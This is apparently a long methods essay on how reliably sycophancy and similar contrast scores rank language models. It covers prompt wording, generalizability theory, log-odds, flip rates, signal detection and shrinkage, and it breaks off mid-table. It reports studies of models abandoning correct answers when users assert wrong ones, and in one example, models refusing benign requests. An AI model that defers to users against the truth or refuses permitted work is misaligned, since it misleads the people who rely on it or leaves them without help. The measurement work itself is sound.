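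A reasonable guess for the correlation between a model's results under two prompts is 0.5. Wang compared the question-by-question results of more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two similarly accurate models is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Independent answers would give twice that variance, so the result implies a correlation of about 0.5. Wang compared different models under the same prompt, whereas a contrast compares one model under two prompts, and Wang's data measure only correctness, not sycophancy or refusal. Still, a model's results under two prompts are probably at least as similar as those of two different models, unless the prompts differ drastically.

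Pairing can't remove sampling error. If a model had the same 70% chance of saying "yes" to every item, its answers would be uncorrelated with the other model's, so pairing would not help. Averaging repeated answers to each item reduces sampling error and makes pairing more effective. For two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives a typical standard error of 6 points for the unpaired difference, 4 for the paired difference, and 1 to 2 for the paired difference between averaged answers.

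Giving all models the same items further improves reliability. Suppose the items on which an opinion strongly sways one model also tend to sway the others, so that the item-level contrasts of any two models correlate at 0.3. Then 30% of the remaining error variance comes from a shift common to all the models, which does not change their ranking. The error variance that affects the ranking falls to 0.00037, and the reliability rises to 0.52.

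Many sycophancy tests include only the questions that a model first answered correctly, because a model that was already wrong has no right answer to abandon. But different models get different questions right, so evaluators can end up comparing contrasts based on different questions without noticing. A model that knows more will be tested on harder questions, where a user's opinion may be more persuasive.

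### How much the wording matters

Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, measured how the size of a sycophancy contrast depends on its wording. They gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions in six African languages. After a model had answered correctly, an English follow-up named a wrong option, either as a possibility or as the correct answer. The contrast is how much more often the model switched to that option when the follow-up asserted that it was correct. They wrote this manipulation in three ways:

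| Weaker suggestion | Assertion | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Candidate answer: X" | "Correct answer: X" | 42.5 |
| "A possible answer is X" | "The correct answer is X" | 28.5 |
| "Consider X as the candidate answer" | "Treat X as the correct answer" | 20.1 |

The average is 30.4 points. Its 95% interval is 28.4 to 32.3 if only the 100 underlying questions are treated as a sample, and 20.7 to 42.0 if the three wordings are too. The wider interval is rough because there are only three wordings, but it is a much better guide to the uncertainty in a sycophancy score.

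Text that is identical in both conditions can also change the contrast. Half of the follow-ups included an instruction to check the question independently, which appeared with both the weaker suggestion and the assertion. The contrast was 20.5 points without this instruction and 40.2 with it, mainly because the instruction made models much less likely to adopt the weaker suggestion.

These figures are averages over the seven models, so they describe a shift in the panel's overall contrast. That shift doesn't affect the ranking if every model gets the same wording. But two models' scores can't be compared if they come from studies that used different prompts, because the wording alone can produce a gap of 22 points. Individual models ranged from 9.2 to 47.0 points, though this is one of the tests that kept only questions a model had first answered correctly, so the models were not all compared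 on the same items.

A change in wording can reorder models only if it affects them unequally. *AfriSyCo* offers a hint of this. When an assertion in Twi was paraphrased, the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B adopted the wrong answer fell from 70.8% to 4.2%, but this result covers only one model in one condition, on 48 cases.

Li and Ni (2026) provide better evidence in *Measured or Real?*. They tested 15 open models on 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two. The contrast here is the difference in accuracy between the two settings. Adding the examples lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%, and the loss ranged from 10 to 51 points across four wordings of the instructions. When Li and Ni moved the same two examples into earlier turns of the chat, the model's two-shot accuracy rose from 67% to 89%, which nearly eliminated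 its contrast. The same change had little effect on Falcon3-3B's two-shot accuracy or its contrast.

Level scores seem less vulnerable to changes in wording than contrast scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, generated five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and gave them to 34 models. Accuracy dropped, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, for those that were guessing, to 87%. Wording effects of a few points can't change a ranking much when the scores are that spread out, but the subtraction that produces a contrast score removes most of the spread.

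### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory has a single error term, so it can't separate error due to items from error due to wordings. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and three colleagues published in 1972, divides the error by source. Each source of variation that the evaluator wants to generalise over, such as items, wordings or graders, is called a *facet*. The analysis estimates how much variance each facet and each combination of facets contributes, then uses these *variance components* to predict the reliability of other designs.

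*Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for researchers who use physiological measurements, explains the theory's two coefficients. The *generalizability coefficient* counts only errors that can change the ranking, so a buyer choosing between models needs this one. The *dependability coefficient* also counts shifts that affect all scores equally. These shifts matter when a score is compared with a fixed threshold, so a regulator who wants to know whether a model's contrast exceeds 10 points needs this coefficient.

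Suppose every model answers every item in every wording under both conditions. A wording here means a matched pair of prompts, like each row of the *AfriSyCo* table. The scores can vary with the model (m), item (i), wording (w) and condition (c), and with any combination of them, which makes 15 components plus sampling error (e). Seven of the components don't involve the condition and cancel in the subtraction. Another four involve the condition but not the model, so they shift every contrast equally. Only four involve both. One of these, the interaction of model and condition, is the true difference between models that the evaluator wants to measure. The other three are error:

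generalizability coefficient = σ²(mc) ÷ [σ²(mc) + σ²(mci)/I + σ²(mcw)/W + σ²(mciw)/(I × W) + σ²(e)/(I × W × R)]

Here I is the number of items, W the number of wordings and R the number of answers sampled for each prompt. A contrast is a difference between two conditions, so each variance enters twice, and the factor of two cancels. If the test uses several graders, they add terms of the same form.

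Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2026), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data*, reach the same kind of coefficient by a different method. They treat the difference as a composite in which the pretest has a weight of −1 and the posttest +1, and estimate how the errors in the two tests covary. They used data from 1,517 students who answered the same 25 questionnaire items before and after a teaching programme. Students' peculiarities on particular items had a correlation of 0.25 between the two tests. From the paper's published components, the coefficient for ranking students of the same teacher by how much they changed is 0.87, compared with 0.83 if the errors are treated as independent. The correction is modest because the students' true changes varied a lot, which is often not true of language model contrasts.

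They also found that leaving a level of the design out of the analysis made the error look smaller and inflated the coefficients. An evaluator who leaves out wordings makes the same kind of mistake.

### Planning a test: items, wordings or repeats

With the formula, an evaluator can compare designs before paying for them. The components in this example are assumed, and they describe the contrast itself, in percentage points:

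| Component | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| True differences between models | 4 | 16 |
| Model and wording | 3 | 9 |
| Model and item | 20 | 400 |
| Model, item and wording | 20 | 400 |
| Sampled answers | 36 | 1,300 |

The components for items and sampled answers add up to 2,100 square points, the variance of one paired difference in the 20-model example. The true spread is 4 points here, compared with 2 in that example, so this panel is easier to rank. The 3 points for model and wording are a guess, but not an unreasonably large one. Messing estimated a corresponding figure of 3.5 points for accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The facet in that estimate was the harness (the system prompt, tools and control loop around the model) rather than the wording.

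With 400 items, one wording and one answer per prompt, the error variance is 1 for items, 9 for wording, 1 for the combination of the two and 3.25 for sampling. That makes 14.25, and a reliability of 16/30.25, or 0.53. The evaluator could then spend five times as much in three ways:

| Items | Wordings | Answers per prompt | Total answers per condition | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.53 |
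| 400 | 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.81 |

With only one wording, reliability cannot exceed 16/25, or 0.64, however many items are used. Four extra wordings raise it to 0.81. Extra wordings can help even when the number of answers stays the same, since 100 items in each of four wordings also give 400 answers per condition but have a reliability of 0.60.

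Sampling more answers to the same prompts is the least effective way to reduce error, whatever the components, because it reduces only the sampling term. New items or wordings reduce that term just as much and also reduce others. For a fixed number of answers, the sampling and three-way terms don't change, so the evaluator can choose between wordings and items by comparing σ²(mcw)/W with σ²(mci)/I and adding to the facet with the larger term. In the first design, the wording term is 9 and the item term is 1, so the evaluator should add wordings first. The two terms are equal at three wordings and about 133 items.

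If wordings affected the models almost equally, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points instead of 3, the advice would reverse, because 2,000 items in one wording would have a reliability of 0.92 and 400 items in five wordings would have a reliability of 0.89. Messing found a similar pattern on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when estimating accuracy rather than ranking models by a contrast. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimate and the prompt for 2.7%, so the best plan was to use all the available questions before adding wordings.

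That 2.7% depends on what counts as a rewording. Messing had written a fifth prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. As a result, many responses were cut off before the model had chosen an answer. Including it and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Messing excluded it because it changed the format of the answer. The decision is harder for a sycophancy test because it isn't obvious whether "Correct answer: X" and "Treat X as the correct answer" are two wordings of the same pressure or two kinds of pressure.

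Estimates of the components are also imprecise when they are based on few wordings. In a simulated example by Kishore, the estimated variance in severity across four prompts was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write.

### Why repeated runs look so reliable

Developers and evaluators often check a test by running it again. If the second run uses the same items and wording, their quirks affect both runs alike and count as agreement. In the planning example, the contrasts from two runs of the 400-item test with one wording would correlate at 27/30.25, or 0.89, and at 0.98 with five answers per prompt. Yet the same test's reliability for ranking models across items and wordings is only 0.58. The repeat correlation for Parikh's "right?" tag also comes from rerunning the same items with the same wording.

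Li and Ni took each model's most probable letter as its answer, so running a prompt again would reproduce every answer, adding no information and giving a reliability of 1. They therefore varied the prompt across 32 configurations, which combined four wordings, four orders of the answer options and the presence or absence of solved examples. With a single configuration, the reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. On three other benchmarks, averaging over all 32 configurations raised the reliability to at least 0.91 wherever a single configuration had given at least 0.2.

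Those coefficients, however, measure how consistently some questions are harder than others for a given model. They do not directly measure how consistently a test ranks the models. A test can rank models consistently even if it ranks questions inconsistently, because each model's score averages over thousands of questions.

Another of Li and Ni's checks tested language models, but it used accuracy rather than a contrast. They compared each model with itself, using half of its wordings and option orders for one score and the other half for the other. Any declared winner was therefore false. A standard method that averaged the results with and without solved examples declared a winner in 18.7% of the splits. A stricter method, which required a clear result in the same direction both with and without examples, declared one in 3.6%. The usual error bars failed because they accounted for chance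 in the questions but not in the prompts. Adding questions would have narrowed the error bars without removing the difference caused by the prompts.

Kishore's example shows the gap between the two kinds of reliability most directly, although its data are simulated and language models are the raters rather than the objects ranked. The models rated 120 short texts by language learners. When one model rated the texts five times with one prompt, agreement between runs was 0.91 to 0.94. The generalizability coefficient, which counts prompts and models as sources of error, was 0.74 for a single rating. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

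The intervals on published leaderboards can also omit sources of error. Those on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, they don't overlap. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

An evaluator can legitimately treat the wording as fixed if the claim is equally narrow, for example that one model gives way more often than another to the exact sentence "Correct answer: X". The effects of that sentence on each model are then part of the true score. But a buyer whose users will phrase opinions in their own words needs a claim that covers other wordings. To support that claim, an evaluator can calculate a split-half reliability in which each half uses different wordings as well as different items.

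## Percentage points, log-odds and flip rates: how the contrast is calculated

Suppose that stating an opinion raises model A's agreement from 50% to 60% and model B's from 2% to 8%. Even if these are true scores with no error in them, the order of the two models depends on how the evaluator calculates the contrast:

| Calculation | Model A | Model B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 10 | 6 | A |
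| Ratio of agreement rates | 60/50 = 1.2 | 8/2 = 4 | B |
| Ratio of disagreement rates | 40/50 = 0.80 | 92/98 = 0.94 | A |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.41 | 1.45 | B |

The last row uses the *odds* of agreement, p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the agreement rate. A's odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and B's from 0.020 to 0.087. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds.

### Which scale answers which question

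A buyer needs percentage points to know how many answers in a hundred will change when users state opinions. A ratio is more useful for rare events. If the rate at which a model helped with dangerous requests rose from 2% to 8%, the fourfold rise would matter more than the 6 points. But a ratio depends on which outcome the evaluator counts. By this measure, B changes more when the evaluator counts agreement, while A changes more when the evaluator counts disagreement.

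Differences in log-odds are meant to measure how strongly a prompt affects a model, regardless of the model's starting rate. Swapping the two outcomes only reverses their sign. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 2% only to about 3%. In general, a small shift η in log-odds changes a rate p by about η × p(1 − p), so the same shift produces the largest change in percentage points when the rate is near 50%.

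In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure sycophancy in log-odds because they consider a change near certainty more important than an equal change near 0.50. A rise in expressed belief from 0.50 to 0.55 is 0.20 in log-odds, while a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 is 1.65. They also replaced the two conditions with 32 prompts per claim, which differ in how strongly the user seems to believe it. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's expressed belief on the user's, so a score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

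The disadvantage of log-odds is that they are noisy when rates are near 0% or 100%. With 400 independent answers per condition, the standard error of the contrast is 1.5 percentage points for B and 3.5 for A. In log-odds, B has the larger error, at 0.40 compared with 0.14 for A. A model that never agrees has log-odds of minus infinity, so evaluators need a workaround. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026), a study of how irrelevant text changes models' answers, adds half an answer to each count. Even with this correction, one agreement in 400 instead of none raises the log-odds by 1.1, nearly three times A's contrast.

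The choice of scale can determine whether the models' contrasts differ at all. In the 20-model example, the neutral scores average 66% with a spread of 10 points. If the opinion raised every model's log-odds by the same 0.38, a model at 66% would gain 8 points, one at 56% would gain 9.1 and one at 76% would gain 6.3. The true contrasts would have a spread of about 1.5 points on the percentage scale and zero on the log-odds scale. With enough items, an evaluator could rank these models reliably in percentage points, but the ranking would reflect only their neutral scores.

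The choice between percentage points and log-odds matters much less if all the models start at similar levels, or if their scores stay between about 30% and 70%, where p(1 − p) barely changes. Other scoring decisions may matter little too. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far models change register with the prompt, combines several contrasts using constants set by judgement. Every alternative way of combining them gave a ranking with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.79 against the published one. Without ties, this means at most about one pair of models in ten changed order. However, the alternatives included equal weights and leaving out one component, which are milder changes than switching from percentage points to log-odds.

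### Floors and ceilings

A model that agrees with 1% of neutral questions can fall by at most one percentage point. If every model in the panel starts near 1%, the contrast mostly repeats the score on the questions with the opinion added, as it did for error rates in the Navon task. High split-half reliability would then not be evidence that the test can measure differences in how much models change.

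The floor also hides differences that matter for measuring a push. Models with true agreement rates of 1% and 0.1% differ by 2.3 in log-odds, but on 400 neutral questions the first would typically agree four times and the second not at all. If both agree 20% of the time once the user gives an opinion, their contrasts are almost equal in percentage points, but the second model's is much larger in log-odds.

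When scores are near the floor in both conditions, a model can look stable because its score has little room to fall. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, irrelevant text had little effect on GPT-4.1's answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, but the model was already getting only 3.8% of them right. Individual questions can also be at a floor or ceiling. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared older and newer versions of two small open models on 2,000 exam questions, with ten answers per question from each version. Cacioli had to exclude 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair because accuracy on them was 0% or 100% in both versions.

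In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7.7 percentage points on average, and larger models lost more, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Differences in starting scores may explain part of this correlation. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that scores 80% is 55 points above guessing, while one that scores 40% is only 15 points above it. If larger models start from higher scores, they could lose more points even if the synonyms removed the same share of every model's advantage over guessing.

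### Why a contrast correlates with its own baseline

Cronbach and Furby's main objection was that the error in the first score also enters the difference, with the opposite sign. If the errors in the two conditions are independent, then:

observed covariance of baseline and contrast = true covariance − var(E₁)

The last term makes the correlation more negative than it should be. For example, the true neutral scores and true contrasts in a panel of similar models might be unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 400 items per condition and rates near 70%, the error variance of a level score is 5.25 square points. Noise alone would then produce an observed correlation of about −0.45 between baseline and contrast, which an evaluator might mistake for evidence that models which rarely agree with neutral questions are more easily swayed.

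Zhang and colleagues showed how much shared error can matter, although they compared questions rather than models. They tested whether adding irrelevant text changed a model's answers more on questions where the model was uncertain. Uncertainty and the squared change correlated at 0.66 when they calculated both from the same answers, but only at 0.21 when they used separate sets of answers. Part of the drop occurred because the smaller sets were noisier, and at that noise level even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.43. Evaluators of models can use the same method by collecting two sets of neutral answers, one for the baseline and one for the contrast.

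The regression that Cronbach and Furby preferred removes the correlation with the observed baseline. Each model's contrast is then its distance from the regression line.

Regression doesn't remove the noise, though. In the 20-model example, the fitted slope would be 0.93 instead of 1, and the reliability of the contrast would rise only from 0.28 to 0.30. A noisy baseline also makes the fitted line too flat. In the panel of similar models, the neutral scores have a reliability of 0.43, so the expected slope is 0.43 when it should be 1. Two models with the same true contrast and true baselines 4 points apart would differ by 2.3 points after the adjustment, and the one with the higher baseline would look more sycophantic. With 20 models, the slope is also imprecise, and a straight line fits poorly if some scores are near a floor or ceiling.

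### Net difference and flip rate

The contrast scores so far are *net* differences, but many studies report a *flip rate*:

net difference = share of answers that switch to agreement − share that switch away from it

flip rate = share that switch to agreement + share that switch away from it

If 12% of a model's answers switch in each direction, the net difference is zero and the flip rate is 24%. Cacioli found a similar pattern when comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, but the newer version was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. A company relying on the older version's answers would need to know about both kinds of change.

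Random answer changes cancel on average in the net difference, but each one adds to the flip rate. If the opinion has no effect on an item, so that a model says "yes" with the same probability p in both conditions, two answers, one from each condition, will still differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an undecided model and 4% for one that says "yes" 98% of the time. Model A in the opening example has a net difference of 10 points. Its flip rate could be 10%, if its answers were perfectly repeatable and only ever moved towards the user, or 50%, if its chance of agreeing were 50% on every neutral question and 60% on every question with the opinion. Ranking models by flip rate therefore partly ranks them by how undecided they are.

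Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this. Cacioli also compared a single zero-temperature answer from each Llama version. Of the 329 questions where the answer changed between right and wrong, 25% showed no reliable change over ten sampled answers. The single-answer comparison also missed 42% of the reliable changes.

Even a flip that isn't random may not be the behaviour of interest. Huang and Zhang point out that a single flip rate counts both a model correcting its own mistake and a model giving in to the user. Reporting wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong flips separately distinguishes the two, although both rates still include random changes.

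### Controls for random and incidental changes

An evaluator can measure the random part of a flip rate by asking the neutral question twice and counting how often the answer changes. Huang and Zhang used this kind of control when they repeated the conversation without the user's objection. Paraphrasing the question the second time is a stricter control, because the count then also includes answers that change with the wording.

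Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, used paraphrases as a control for framing effects. They gave models two-way decisions, including moral dilemmas, medical triage and Supreme Court cases. Some versions of the text emphasised particular values, while others emphasised short-term or long-term consequences or described an option more vividly. A model's decision was the majority of ten sampled answers, which removed much of the sampling noise. These are the flip rates of three open models, in percent:

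| Framing | Model | Framed text | Paraphrase | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9 | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| Values | Mistral 7B | 36.3 | 21.4 | 14.9 |
| Values | Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Time | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 23.3 | 6.9 |
| Time | Mistral 7B | 23.0 | 15.9 | 7.1 |
| Time | Qwen2.5 7B | 37.9 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| Vividness | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 | 18.5 | −1.1 |
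| Vividness | Mistral 7B | 8.6 | 11.3 | −2.7 |
| Vividness | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0.0 |

Up to 17% of decisions changed when the language was made vivid, but paraphrases changed just as many, so there is no sign that vividness had an effect. Without the paraphrases as a control, vividness would appear to matter, and Llama would appear the most sensitive to it. Across six model families, the average excess over the paraphrase flip rate was 21.3 percentage points for values, 8.6 for time and about zero for vividness. The control can also change a comparison between models. Llama's flip rate under time framing was 7 points higher than Mistral's, but their excesses were almost equal.

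Subtracting the paraphrase rate corrects only approximately for wording noise. Suppose framing would reverse a share f of two-way decisions and wording noise independently reverses a share q. A decision that both reverse ends up unchanged, so the observed flip rate is f + q − 2fq. Subtracting q leaves an excess of f(1 − 2q), which is 40% smaller than the true effect if q is 20%. Dividing the excess by 1 − 2q would correct this, but it would also magnify noise in the estimate.

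Net differences need controls as well, because the added text can shift answers in one direction for reasons other than sycophancy. The forum post *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025) tested one model, Mistral 7B Instruct, on multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 41% when the user suggested a wrong answer. An unfinished sentence, "I think the answer is", lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Mentioning a wrong option in an irrelevant context, such as a shop named "Answer A", lowered it by 19 points, but the drop was only 7 points when a neutral word replaced the letter. The author attributed the 12-point difference to repetition of the option's name. Subtracting this and the 1-point effect of the unfinished sentence left about 22 of the original 34 points as sycophancy.

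This calculation assumes that the effects add up, and one small model isn't enough to show how they vary. Adding a control can also make a contrast less reliable, even if it makes it more valid. The original baseline cancels out, so the corrected contrast combines the scores from the four other conditions. If their errors are independent, its error variance is twice that of a simple contrast. In the 20-model example, reliability would fall from 0.28 to 0.16 if the spread of true contrasts stayed the same.

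### Reliable changes within one model

Zhang and colleagues separated real changes from random ones by asking each question many times. They gave eight models up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, both alone and after about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless made-up words. Each model answered every question 20 times in each condition. For the condition with made-up words, they used ten different passages and collected two answers with each.

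Average accuracy usually changed little. GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, for example, stayed the same to one decimal place. To measure the changes that cancelled out, Zhang and colleagues averaged the absolute change per question. Random changes inflate this measure, as they do a flip rate, so the researchers simulated how large it would be if the text had no effect and subtracted the result. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, 2.2 of the observed 4.6 points were noise. After the correction, the highest value for any model and benchmark was 13.6 points.

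They then randomly split the 20 answers per condition into two halves, calculated the change on each question separately for each half, and correlated the two sets of changes across questions. The average correlation over the eight models was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, 0.62 on GPQA, 0.60 on SimpleQA and 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. When adjusted to estimate the reliability of all 20 answers, 0.73 becomes 0.84 and 0.50 becomes 0.67.

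These values are substantial for a difference score, but like Li and Ni's coefficients, they describe the order of questions within one model, not the ranking of the eight models. Each model could have a stable set of sensitive questions even if all eight were equally sensitive overall.

The sensitive questions were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because by the attenuation formula a true correlation of 0.30 would have been measured as at least 0.22. The earlier calculation of the benefit of giving every model the same items assumed a correlation of 0.3. If the correlation were also zero on a sycophancy test, using the same items would not cancel any of the item error in the differences between the models' contrasts.

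### Separating sensitivity from readiness to say "yes"

Signal detection theory replaces the single contrast with two scores. It assumes that a model responds "yes", or refuses, whenever the evidence for doing so exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the model separates cases that warrant the response from those that don't. The *criterion*, c, measures where the threshold lies. If H is the response rate when the response is warranted, F is the rate when it isn't, and z converts a rate into its position on a standard normal curve, then:

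d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose one model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones, while another refuses 99% and 70%. Both have a d′ of 1.8, so by that measure they tell the two kinds of request apart equally well, even though the difference in refusal rates is 60 percentage points for the first and 29 for the second. The models differ in c, which is −0.4 for the first and −1.4 for the second. A more negative c means that a model refuses more readily.

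*Represented but misread* (2026) tested the method's assumption by asking models to identify AI-written texts. If the assumption holds, telling a model that 80% of the texts are AI-written, rather than 20%, should move its criterion but not change its sensitivity. The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated shares, which is another floor or ceiling problem. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average, but the change was statistically clear in 28 comparisons. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation, but the criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model.

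Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measured sensitivity and criterion in 44 open models. Each of their 1,880 questions describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. A fixed rule scores how much the tool would help or harm, from −3 to +3. Sensitivity is the slope of the model's "yes" rate against this score, and the criterion is the score at which the fitted curve crosses 50%.

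When Dong and colleagues randomly divided the tools into halves, the corrected split-half reliability was 0.959 for sensitivity and 0.991 for the criterion. Questions in different halves could still describe the same situation, so they also tried a stricter split that kept each situation in one half, which gave 0.906 and 0.973. Both measures were still highly reliable. Sensitivity was less reliable than the criterion, which is consistent with the algebra because sensitivity depends on the difference between "yes" rates. The models varied widely, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and a less varied panel would probably give lower reliability.

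The criterion's high reliability doesn't establish what it measures. On the standard wording, most models seemed reluctant to act. Dong and colleagues therefore also asked 16 of the models reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the person should use it. A preference for the word "no" raises the criterion on the standard wording and lowers it on the reversed wording, so averaging the two values cancels this effect. For four of the models, the apparent reluctance then almost disappeared, because they had mostly been favouring the word "no".

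Sensitivity also generalized to other tests better than the criterion did. Across 18 models, it correlated at 0.67 to 0.70 with sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks of when to act. The criterion was not clearly correlated with the criterion on three of the four, and its correlation of 0.51 on the other depended on three models. The criterion was therefore more reliable within the test, but it poorly predicted how readily the same models would act in another.

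## Shrinkage towards the group average and its effect on a ranking

In the 20-model example, the panel average is 8 points and the highest observed contrast would typically be about 15. If the evaluator retested that top model on new items, its expected contrast would be only about 10. A model usually reaches the top of a noisy table because its true contrast is fairly large and its errors also happened to raise its score. Its true contrast would be the same on the retest, but the new errors would probably not raise the score as much.

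Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, compared the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each in the 1970 season with their averages over the rest of it. A batting average is the share of a player's attempts that end in a hit. All six players who had started above 0.300 did worse over the rest of the season, and the three with the lowest averages did better. Roberto Clemente, who had the highest early average, fell from 0.400 to 0.346.

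The same thing happens on leaderboards of language models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split the tasks of 14 benchmarks into halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. On average, the leader's first score was off by 2.4 percentage points. On the full set of 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, they estimate that luck inflated the top score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points. These are level scores, which are more reliable than contrasts. In the 20-model example, the top contrast is inflated by about 5 points.

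### The shrinkage formula

The best estimate of a model's true contrast therefore lies somewhere between its observed contrast and the average of the panel:

estimated true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

Moving estimates towards the average in this way is called *shrinkage*. Kelley published the formula for test scores in 1927. *Applications of Bayesian Methods to the Prediction of Educational Performance* (Novick, Jackson and colleagues, 1971) gives the example of a student who gets both questions wrong on a two-question test, which corresponds to a score of 10, and whose school average is 25. A test this short might have a reliability of 0.30, which gives an estimate of 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 25 = 20.5.

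For the model with an observed contrast of 15 points, the reliability is 0.276 before rounding, so the estimate is 8 + 0.276 × 7 = 9.9 points. If true scores and errors are normally distributed, the uncertainty that remains also follows a normal distribution, called the *posterior*. Its standard deviation is:

√(variance of true scores × (1 − reliability)) = √(4 × 0.724) = 1.7 points

The model's true contrast thus has a 95% chance of lying between 6.6 and 13.3 points, which excludes the published figure of 15.

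Shrinkage can still help when the evaluator has to estimate the group mean and the reliability from the same noisy scores, as is the case in practice. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) considers three or more unknown averages, each measured once with normal errors of equal and known size. It proves that shrinking the measurements towards a fixed point, by an amount calculated from the data, gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true averages are. The same is true of shrinking the measurements towards their own mean if there are at least four of them.

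The guarantee covers the total squared error for the group, not the error for each member. For the baseball players, Efron and Morris calculated a reliability of 0.21, so they moved every early average most of the way to the mean. The total squared error fell by more than two thirds, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players. But in the worst case, the expected squared error for a single player in a group of that size is 4.6 times what it would be without shrinkage.

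According to a formula in the textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, shrinkage should reduce the typical error of a contrast in the 20-model example from 3.2 points to 2.0, even though the evaluator has to estimate the reliability. Giving all 20 models the panel average would alone reduce it to 2.1 points. Nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring the differences between the models, because the test contains so little information about them.

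### When shrinkage changes the order

If every model was measured with equal precision and all are shrunk towards the same mean, the formula multiplies every distance from the mean by the same number. The gaps become more realistic, and in the example the 14 points between the highest and lowest contrasts shrink to about 4. But the order stays the same, so the shrunken table has as many models in the wrong place as the raw one.

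The order can change if some models were tested more precisely than others. Suppose the evaluator tested another model on only 100 items per condition and observed a contrast of 20 points. The error variance is four times as large, so its reliability is 4/46, or 0.087:

| Model | Items per condition | Observed contrast | Reliability | Shrunken contrast | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
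| First | 400 | 15 | 0.276 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Second | 100 | 20 | 0.087 | 9.0 | 1.9 |

The second model had the larger observed contrast, but after shrinkage it has the smaller estimate. The new order is more likely to be right than the old one, but the first model has only a 64% chance of having the larger true contrast.

Efron and Morris found a more extreme case in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above the rate expected for its age structure, but the standard error was 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced this excess to 3.5% and moved the city from first place to twelfth. The city that replaced it in first place had an observed excess of 21% with a standard error of only 4 points, so shrinkage barely changed its estimate.

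Models can also change places in the ranking if their scores are shrunk towards different means. Suppose the 20 models belong to two equally large families with average true contrasts of 7 and 9 points, and the true contrasts within each family have a standard deviation of 1.7. The reliability within a family is then 0.22. A model from the first family with an observed contrast of 12 points would have an estimate of 8.1, while a model from the second with an observed contrast of 10 points would have an estimate of 9.2. Shrinking towards family means makes the estimates more accurate on average, but a developer could fairly object that its model's estimate was lowered because of how other models in the family behaved.

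### How many pairs a ranking gets wrong

Reliability can be converted into the probability that two randomly chosen models appear in the right order. The observed gap between two models and their true gap correlate at the square root of the reliability. If both are normally distributed around zero, the probability that they have the same sign is:

probability of the correct order = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) ÷ π

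A panel of 20 models has 190 pairs, so the expected number of mistakes is:

| Reliability | Pairs in the correct order | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95 |
| 0.28 | 68% | 62 |
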